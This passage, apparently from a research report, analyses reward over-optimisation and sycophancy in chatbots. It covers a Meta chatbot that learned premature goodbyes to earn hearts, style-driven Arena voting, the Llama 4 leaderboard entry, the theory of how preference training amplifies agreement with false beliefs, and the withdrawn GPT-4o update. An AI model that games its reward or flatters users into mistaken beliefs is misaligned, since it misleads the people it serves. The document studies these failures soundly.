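where α reflects how fast the true reward rises at first and β how strongly over-optimisation drags it down. The values of α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. For best-of-N the peak is at d = α/2β. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, for instance, the gold reward peaks when d is 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, and by d = 4 the whole gain has gone.

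The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N−1)/N. Choosing the best of four replies gives a divergence of only 0.64, and a divergence of 4 would require choosing from about 147. A single round of best-of-four therefore changes the model only a little. Meta's training repeated it for about 10,000 steps, each starting from the model produced by the last, so it could change the model much more.

Gao and colleagues fitted the formula for best-of-N on N up to 1,000, and it remained accurate up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

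Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length during training did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

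More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived and tested a rule for how much improvement a set of comparisons can support. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best possible gain grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

Once the budget K exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, increasing it further brings no gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which roughly doubles the useful budget. The attainable gain rises by only about 41%, because it grows with the square root of log M. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, this rule explained 99% of the variation in the smallest reward model's peak gain. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so it is more certain that the gain grows slowly than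 that it follows a square root.

Another remedy is to collect new preferences on the latest model's answers and retrain the reward model, as Meta did for AI Studio. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this with small models. Over-optimisation decreased, especially when they kept the data from earlier rounds, but most methods improved little after the third round and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

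All these experiments measure how far a reward model's scores diverge from the judgments of whoever supplied its labels. Meta blames this kind of divergence for the failure of V12, the AI Studio model that scored well and then lost engagement. The goodbyes are mostly a different failure, because P[Love] correctly predicted that hearts would go up, but hearts were a poor measure of whether users were helped. A better classifier would learn that users who have just said hello don't give hearts for a farewell, so the absurd cases might disappear. But it would also learn more precisely when an early goodbye does get a heart, and training on its score would reinforce those goodbyes.

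Meta had deliberately kept the reward from favouring longer answers, a well-known shortcut. The correlation between P[Love]'s scores and length was only 0.10, so the model had little to gain from writing more. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that closing off one shortcut can push a model towards another. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty on length. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also began to express more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused the shift. Something similar may have happened with hearts, but Meta didn't train a version without the length control to compare against.

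### Style in public votes

Companies also compete for approval on public voting sites. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. Each vote compares two answers to the same prompt, which avoids some of the problems with heart reactions. But most voters aren't trained and don't follow guidelines, and style affects their choices.

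*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and found that the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. To separate such effects from the rest of a model's appeal, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, added differences in length and formatting to the ranking formula, which then estimated a strength for each feature as it did for each model. Length had a larger effect than any formatting feature. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

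Voters also respond to tone. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a language model classified the tone of each chatbot's replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts that ask for rudeness, such as "Roast me".

The most detailed evidence comes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes across 116 models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. Controlling for length and language as well reduced the figure to 11%, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 53%. Length added 8% to the odds and emojis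 3%. A more varied vocabulary added 17%, more than any kind of formatting.

Under strong optimisation pressure, even a slight edge of 53 to 47 in votes could lead a model to use bold text almost everywhere, including for readers who dislike it.

### Hack or preference?

These correlations don't show whether voters are being fooled. A long answer may win because it looks thorough or because it is thorough. Bold text may distract from a weak argument or help the reader find the part they need. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French dataset, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting.

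Some of the French results suggest voters have sensible tastes. Code blocks, the boxes that set off program text, raised an answer's odds with voters by 13% on coding requests and lowered them by 6% on writing requests. Bold text helped explanations and summaries but did not detectably help translations, where it has little use. These breakdowns are tentative because a simple keyword search sorted the prompts into tasks.

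Another result suggests that formatting wins votes partly through first impressions. More bold text raised the odds of winning by 16% when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 3% when they voted after several. The advantage of a varied vocabulary hardly changed. However, people chose whether to keep chatting, and those who did may have had different needs from those who stopped.

If style were only a bias, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw ranking and one adjusted for formatting with seven such tests. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with every test, although none of the differences was statistically clear. This may be because stronger models format their answers better. Settling whether style is a bias would take an experiment that shows people the same content in different styles.

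The goodbyes are plainly reward hacking, because a user who says hello doesn't want a farewell. The cheerful tone that came with them is harder to classify. Users gave it more hearts and may well have enjoyed it, but the annotator-trained helpfulness score fell. That trade-off could be acceptable in casual chat but might not be in a conversation about a medical symptom.

### The Llama 4 entry on LMArena

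In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. The score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many people assumed Meta had released this version, then noticed that the released model lacked its expressive, emoji-filled replies. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of its contests and changed its rules.

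The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth when the site corrected for style. The ordinary version came 32nd when the site added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The gap between second and 32nd shows how much tuning for chat can matter to voters. This gap is much larger than the drop from the style correction, probably because the two versions also differed in ways the correction doesn't measure.

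Meta did not publish how it trained the experimental version, so nobody outside the company can tell whether hearts, votes or annotators' choices shaped it. Votes can also influence which model a company enters, even if the company never trains on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists well over a dozen unreleased models on the site, under codenames such as "kronus" and "polus", whose replies named Meta as their maker. A company that tests many versions and promotes the one with the most votes is applying best-of-N selection to whole models.

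Whether the entry was a hack depends on what the score was used for. Second place may have accurately reflected how much voters liked the entry's replies. But Meta used the ranking to advertise Maverick, and the Maverick that people could download was a different model that voters liked much less.

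## Why optimising for preference increases agreement with users

Agreeing with users can change whether a reply is correct, unlike early goodbyes and heavy formatting, which change how it reads. Shapira and colleagues worked out when preference training makes a model agree more often with users who are mistaken. They first calculate how optimising a given reward changes the model's answers, then trace that reward back to the comparisons it came from.

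### How training multiplies a preference

Let x be a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, like the investor who expects a new restaurant to repay them within six months. Let A(x, y) be 1 if the answer y endorses the belief and 0 if y corrects it. A model's sycophancy is the average of A over its answers to such prompts. This excludes agreement with true beliefs and mistakes on questions where the user expressed no view.

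Shapira and colleagues start from the exact solution given earlier but define β the other way up, so that a larger β means more optimisation pressure:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

As before, π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained model and r is the reward. Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers. Training makes an answer more common if its exp(βr) is above Z.

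The paper's Theorem 1 turns this into a rule for any trait. Let g(x, y) measure how much of the trait an answer has. Then

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. Z is always positive, so the trait grows exactly when the covariance is positive. The rule holds whatever g measures, so it applies to a chatbot's goodbyes as well as its agreement with users.

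For a yes-or-no trait such as agreement, the rule becomes a comparison of two groups:

rise in agreement = p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p₁ is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, p₀ is the share that correct the user, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of the agreeing and correcting answers.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, each agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, each correction earns 0.5, and β is 2. Then m₁ is exp(2), or 7.39, and m₀ is exp(1), or 2.72. Z is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72, or 4.12. Agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 4.12, or 0.24, from 30% to about 54%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means that people choose the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. In this example, that fairly mild preference is enough to turn a model that usually corrects the user into one that usually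 agrees.

The product p₁ · p₀ is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same answer, so a model that is certain of the facts barely changes. If it agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same rewards and the same β raise this to 2.7%. But certainty gives less protection as β increases. With β at 10, the same model would agree 60% of the time.

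When pressure is weak, the rise is roughly β · p₁ · p₀ times the difference between the two groups' average rewards, so the averages are enough to predict the direction of change. In the example, this formula gives a rise of 21 percentage points, compared with the exact figure of 24.

Average scores can be misleading under strong pressure, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few top-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% are excellent and score 5. Agreeing answers have a much higher average score. With β at 0.5, agreement rises from 30% to 39%, but with β at 2 it falls to 1.4% because the excellent corrections receive most of the weight. The opposite happens if the rare high-scoring answers are unusually charming flattery. A developer who tests a lightly trained model may therefore see a trend that reverses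 under stronger pressure.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y, so that U is close to 1 for the best answers. Then

change in average g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Raising U to the power N−1 shrinks it towards zero for all but the top answers. When N is 16, an answer of median quality gets a factor of about 0.00003, and one at the 90th percentile gets 0.21. In the running example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so best-of-four returns a correction only when all four candidates are corrections. This happens 24% of the time, so agreement rises to 76%. A reward gap of 0.01 would have the same effect as one of 0.5, because best-of-N uses only the ranking.

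### Where the reward gap comes from

Optimisation can enlarge an existing reward gap between agreeing with users and correcting them, but it can't create one. When the reward model is fitted, the gap comes only from comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Comparing two flattering answers helps the reward model rank flattering answers against each other, but doesn't train it to score flattery above correction.

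Shapira and colleagues summarise the mixed pairs in a single number, the mixed-pair bias:

B = average over mixed pairs of log( P / (1 − P) )

P is the probability that people prefer the agreeing answer. The logarithm converts P into the score difference that gives that probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. If P is 62% for every mixed pair, B is 0.5. When the formula reproduces people's preferences exactly, B equals the difference between the average rewards of the two groups, so a positive B means that weak optimisation will increase agreement.

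Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative B. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. The log-odds are +0.41 for the tactful answers and −4.6 for the fawning ones, so the rare heavy defeats pull the weighted average, B, down to about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however close the overall win rate is to 100%.

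This is not very reassuring in practice, because average rewards determine the outcome only when optimisation pressure is weak. In the same example with β at 2, training almost eliminates the fawning answers, but the tactful ones gain from their slight advantage and agreement rises from 30% to 46%. The model becomes more sycophantic, and its sycophancy is harder to detect because more of it is tactful.

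Real preferences won't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The paper therefore gives a margin of safety: the average reward gap is at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and the average error is two percentage points, any B above 0.22 guarantees a gap in favour of agreement. That corresponds to people choosing agreement about 56% of the time.

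The bias favours answers that match the user's beliefs, whatever those are. If supporters of a policy reward answers that praise it and opponents reward answers that attack it, both groups are rewarding agreement. A company can therefore balance its data across the two sides of a political issue and still train the reward model to favour agreement.

### What the preference data contain

The evidence that people reward agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which answer people chose. It predicted 71% of choices correctly on new pairs,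 about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a win, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but if the agreeing response won 56% of mixed pairs, agreement would still rise from 30% to 41% with β at 2.

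Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and used them to test the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot. The preference model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the model still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained corrections too, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up.

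Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeating a user's mistakes and praising work because the user liked it both became more common. Both results are consistent with the amplification theorem, since the effect depends on which answers the starting model gives and how the reward scores them.

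*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Meta, distinguishes between appropriate and inappropriate agreement. The study used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's grades for inappropriate agreement matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable.

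| Dataset | Who chose the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if the request were their own | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the voting site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment it is stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that annotators reward flattery. But they note that comparisons in which the user was right can teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

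Shapira and colleagues' theory leaves out this kind of spillover. It assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can take any value for any answer to any prompt, so what people prefer when the user is right doesn't affect the reward when the user is wrong. A real reward model has to generalise from limited examples. Because users are often right, it may learn to score agreement highly even when they are wrong. Sycophancy could then increase even if people always preferred a correction when one was due.

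### When the person who asked also gives the rating

People might prefer agreement for two reasons. They may find a supportive answer kinder, regardless of who asked the question, or they may share the user's mistake, so the agreeing answer looks correct to them. The second reason should be strongest when the rater is also the user. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the author of a prompt also rates the answers than when an independent annotator does.

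If this is right, it matters a great deal for training for engagement, because hearts, thumbs-up clicks and return visits all come from the person who asked. The restaurant investor has already decided that the plan is smart, while a stranger reading the same two replies has no savings at stake and no friend to defend.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and it appears that no one has published a direct test. The Meta figures come closest to one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own prompts, and they favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims far more than the other two groups did. Across all claims, though, they favoured agreement slightly less than the HH-RLHF crowdworkers did. The datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers, so the large difference could have other causes.

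The crowdworkers who judged the misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues were not the people who supposedly held them, so that experiment can't settle the question either. A proper test would show the same pairs of answers to both the people who wrote the prompts and strangers, and would include many prompts whose writers are wrong. Any company with a feedback button could run this test, and it would be cheap compared with training a chatbot.

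Even a positive result wouldn't make independent annotators better in every way, since they know less about what the author needed.

### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues checked how often existing reward models favour agreement with a user's false belief. They added such beliefs to questions from standard tests of factual knowledge. In some cases, the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one ("but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

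For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. This happened slightly more often with the challenge than with the suggestion, and the larger reward models favoured these answers no less often than the smallest did.

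The researchers then divided the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

The best-of-N result is good evidence for the mechanism, because a tilt measured on one model's answers predicted what happened to another model's answers. It is weaker evidence about people, because the study measured the reward models' scores and not the human choices behind them. It therefore didn't test the link from mixed-pair bias to reward.

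The figure of 30–40% is also rough. The two sets of answers came from different instructions and may differ in warmth or confidence as well as agreement, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no real mistake. One of the paper's three randomly chosen examples of the scores asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which leaves little to correct.

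On the other 60–70% of prompts, the reward was higher for correcting the user than for agreeing. Preference training should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts, so the overall effect depends on which kind of prompt is more common in use and how large the differences in reward are.

### A penalty for agreement

The same mathematics yields a remedy. Suppose the developer subtracts an amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. This multiplies the weights of the agreeing answers by exp(−βλ). To keep agreement where it started, the two groups must have equal average weights:

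exp(−βλ) · m₁ = m₀

Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)

In the running example, the penalty is ½ · log(7.39 / 2.72) = 0.5, which cancels the reward gap, so agreement stays at 30%. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the penalty is zero, because training wouldn't increase agreement even without it.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty makes the smallest change needed to stop agreement from rising. Among all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, it gives the one closest in KL divergence to the fully trained policy. A well-written correction keeps its advantage over a clumsy one, because the penalty applies equally to all agreeing answers and not to corrections. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a single value that prevents a rise on average, although agreement may still rise on some prompts and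 fall on others.

The penalty only stops sycophancy from growing, so the model in the example still endorses a false belief three times in ten. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect during training that the model is agreeing and that the user is wrong. For example, the model might wish the restaurant investor luck and explain how to write up a loan agreement, without calling six months realistic or correcting the belief. If the detector classifies that reply as neutral, training will favour it over open agreement, and the model may learn to endorse mistakes by omission. The detector is another proxy, so it can be over-optimised like any other reward.

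Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a related result with a reward model that scores answers on a list of named behaviours, which makes the weight on each behaviour easy to find and change. The weight on sycophancy was positive, so the model rewarded it. Penalising sycophancy instead made the model's ratings less sensitive to whether the user had said they liked or disliked the content.

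That reward model was trained on judgements by Gemma, a language model following a written constitution that discourages sycophancy. This complicates another of Shapira and colleagues' suggestions, that feedback from rules or other models could avoid human raters' biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar problem when a language model turned values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria. They trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps on criteria that emphasised these values, and it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played them down. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause problems, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

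### Sycophancy before preference training

The theorem describes a change from a starting point that may already be sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and suggested that earlier stages of training had contributed.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. They used three tests of whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, and validates people who ask for advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

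The largest increases in agreement with users often came during fine-tuning, before preference training. On the advice test, fine-tuning took SmolLM3 from 41% to 77%, and preference training then brought it down to 74%. The largest increase from preference training was in Tülu 3's agreement with opinions, from 85% to 92%. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the two sets of examples had a similar average level of sycophancy by the researchers' internal measure.

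But these results don't rule out preferences as a cause of sycophancy. By that same measure, the preferred answers in the comparison data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones for all three models. Larger models that had already gone through preference training also wrote much of the fine-tuning data. A small model that imitates them may pick up sycophancy they learned from that training. Yang and colleagues could not trace this because the larger models' training recipes are secret.

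Researchers disagree about the origins of sycophancy partly because they use the word for two behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every model shifted towards B, including those trained only to predict text. Those models already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable stranger.

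The pattern was different when a user objected to a correct answer. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answer, while the later versions dropped it much more often. The released models gave in more than half the time on the questions they had been least certain about. Tülu 3 gave in most often after fine-tuning and less often after preference training, but OLMo 2 gave in more often after each stage of training.

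Yao and colleagues also measured how strongly each model favoured its own answer before anyone objected. Further training made the models favour their answers much more strongly, so a claim in the prompt changed fewer answers even though it shifted the models about as much as before. This resembles the protection that certainty gives in the theorem. But most of the models lost this protection when the user named a wrong alternative after they had answered, and they switched nearly as readily on the questions where they had been surest as on other questions.

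Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied a much broader set of models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They asked the models for moral verdicts and found that both kinds of yielding usually appeared before fine-tuning or preference training. This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' findings on objections. However, Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict themselves, and a model may abandon an answer written for it more easily than one it generated.

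The rate at which an opposing opinion overturned a model's verdict typically changed by 11 percentage points between the basic and released versions, rising in some cases and falling in others. But later training largely determined which questions a model changed its verdict on. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Huang and Cai first predicted these questions from how an earlier or related model behaved without pressure. Adding results from the version produced by Tülu's own preference-training stage reduced the remaining error by 85%, compared with only 19% for a model built from the same basic model but with different later training.

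This is roughly what we would expect from the reward-tilt experiment. If the reward favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, training can make a model agree more on some questions and less on many others, while the average barely changes. A developer who checks only the average could miss that the model has become better at correcting people about history but worse at correcting them about their investments.

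## Whether users reward sycophancy: the GPT-4o update and later experiments

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training reward. OpenAI described what happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

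### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trains each ChatGPT update by reinforcement learning, with reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's written guidelines for its models), and whether users like them. Staff test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine the promising ones. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, to the training data, and to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

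The resulting model praised almost anything. When one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

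According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 higher than flattery, and two new signals each score flattery 1 point higher than a correction. If a developer adds either new signal alone with 20% of the weight, the correction still scores higher by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the change would pass a test. If the developer adds both, each with 20% of the weight, the primary signal keeps only 60%, and flattery scores higher by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, so training teaches the model to flatter.

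This explanation is still a hypothesis. OpenAI knew what it had added and could see that the new model was more sycophantic. But it called its diagnosis an early assessment, and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift and that the other changes "may" have contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. To measure the effect of the clicks, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them, and neither account reports such a test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write more bluntly that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, but they don't describe an experiment either.

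The two accounts also differ on whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was new. The first presents it as a routine part of how OpenAI teaches its models, and says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The second says the April update introduced a reward based on those clicks. Earlier models may have learned from them in some other way. Meta's experience with hearts makes the clicks a plausible cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change they explain.

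### Why the company released it

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, and then an A/B test on a small share of users. The offline results for the April model generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, and its users seemed to like the model.

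Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return visits also counted in its favour, because the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team.

The warning came from people who had talked to the model. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. Either way, OpenAI had a warning and chose to trust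 the user figures, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it partly measured the same clicks that training had just rewarded. An engagement test can catch a fault only if the fault puts people off. This happened when Meta released V12, a character model that Meta's reward model had overrated, and real users wrote less. OpenAI's users came back more often, so an engagement test made the sycophantic model look better.

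OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints about the update to OpenAI's most vocal users, and the company published no figures on how other users reacted, so the complaints don't show that most users disliked it.

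OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let volunteers try some models early, and to block releases over personality or honesty problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This weighting should help only with users who tire of flattery.

### What became of GPT-4o

The withdrawal removed the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but the model was still too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March whose improvements in mathematics, science and coding it wanted to keep. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GPT-4o stayed the default until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating.

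Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after paying subscribers complained. According to OpenAI (2026), they needed more time to move their work to another model. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Many of them protested. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, although the company scheduled the oldest version there for shutdown on 23 October. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign to save GPT-4o, describes supporters asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights as an archive.

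The campaign shows that some people became deeply attached to GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence about the April update, which lasted only a few days. The 0.1% figure is also a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o, because users had to seek it out once GPT-5 was the default.

### Approval against disapproval

Randomised experiments can test whether people generally prefer a sycophantic chatbot. The most widely cited are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often eleven models approved of users' actions. One set of prompts was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

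Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives to a version of GPT-4o and discussed it for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies on seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

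| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) |
| Reading a reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) |
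| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher for quality and trusted the adviser more. Among those who wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

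The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they don't show that people prefer sycophancy to a balanced answer. In the live experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that condemned them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

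No one had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, either. A participant who had done nothing wrong might have received the same condemnation, and it would then be reasonable for them to be less willing to apologise. The experiments with imagined disputes are stronger evidence of bad judgement because the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault.

Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they only asked people, a few minutes after a single exchange, what they would do. The reported A/B test of HH measured actual return visits, though OpenAI hasn't published the numbers.

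### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

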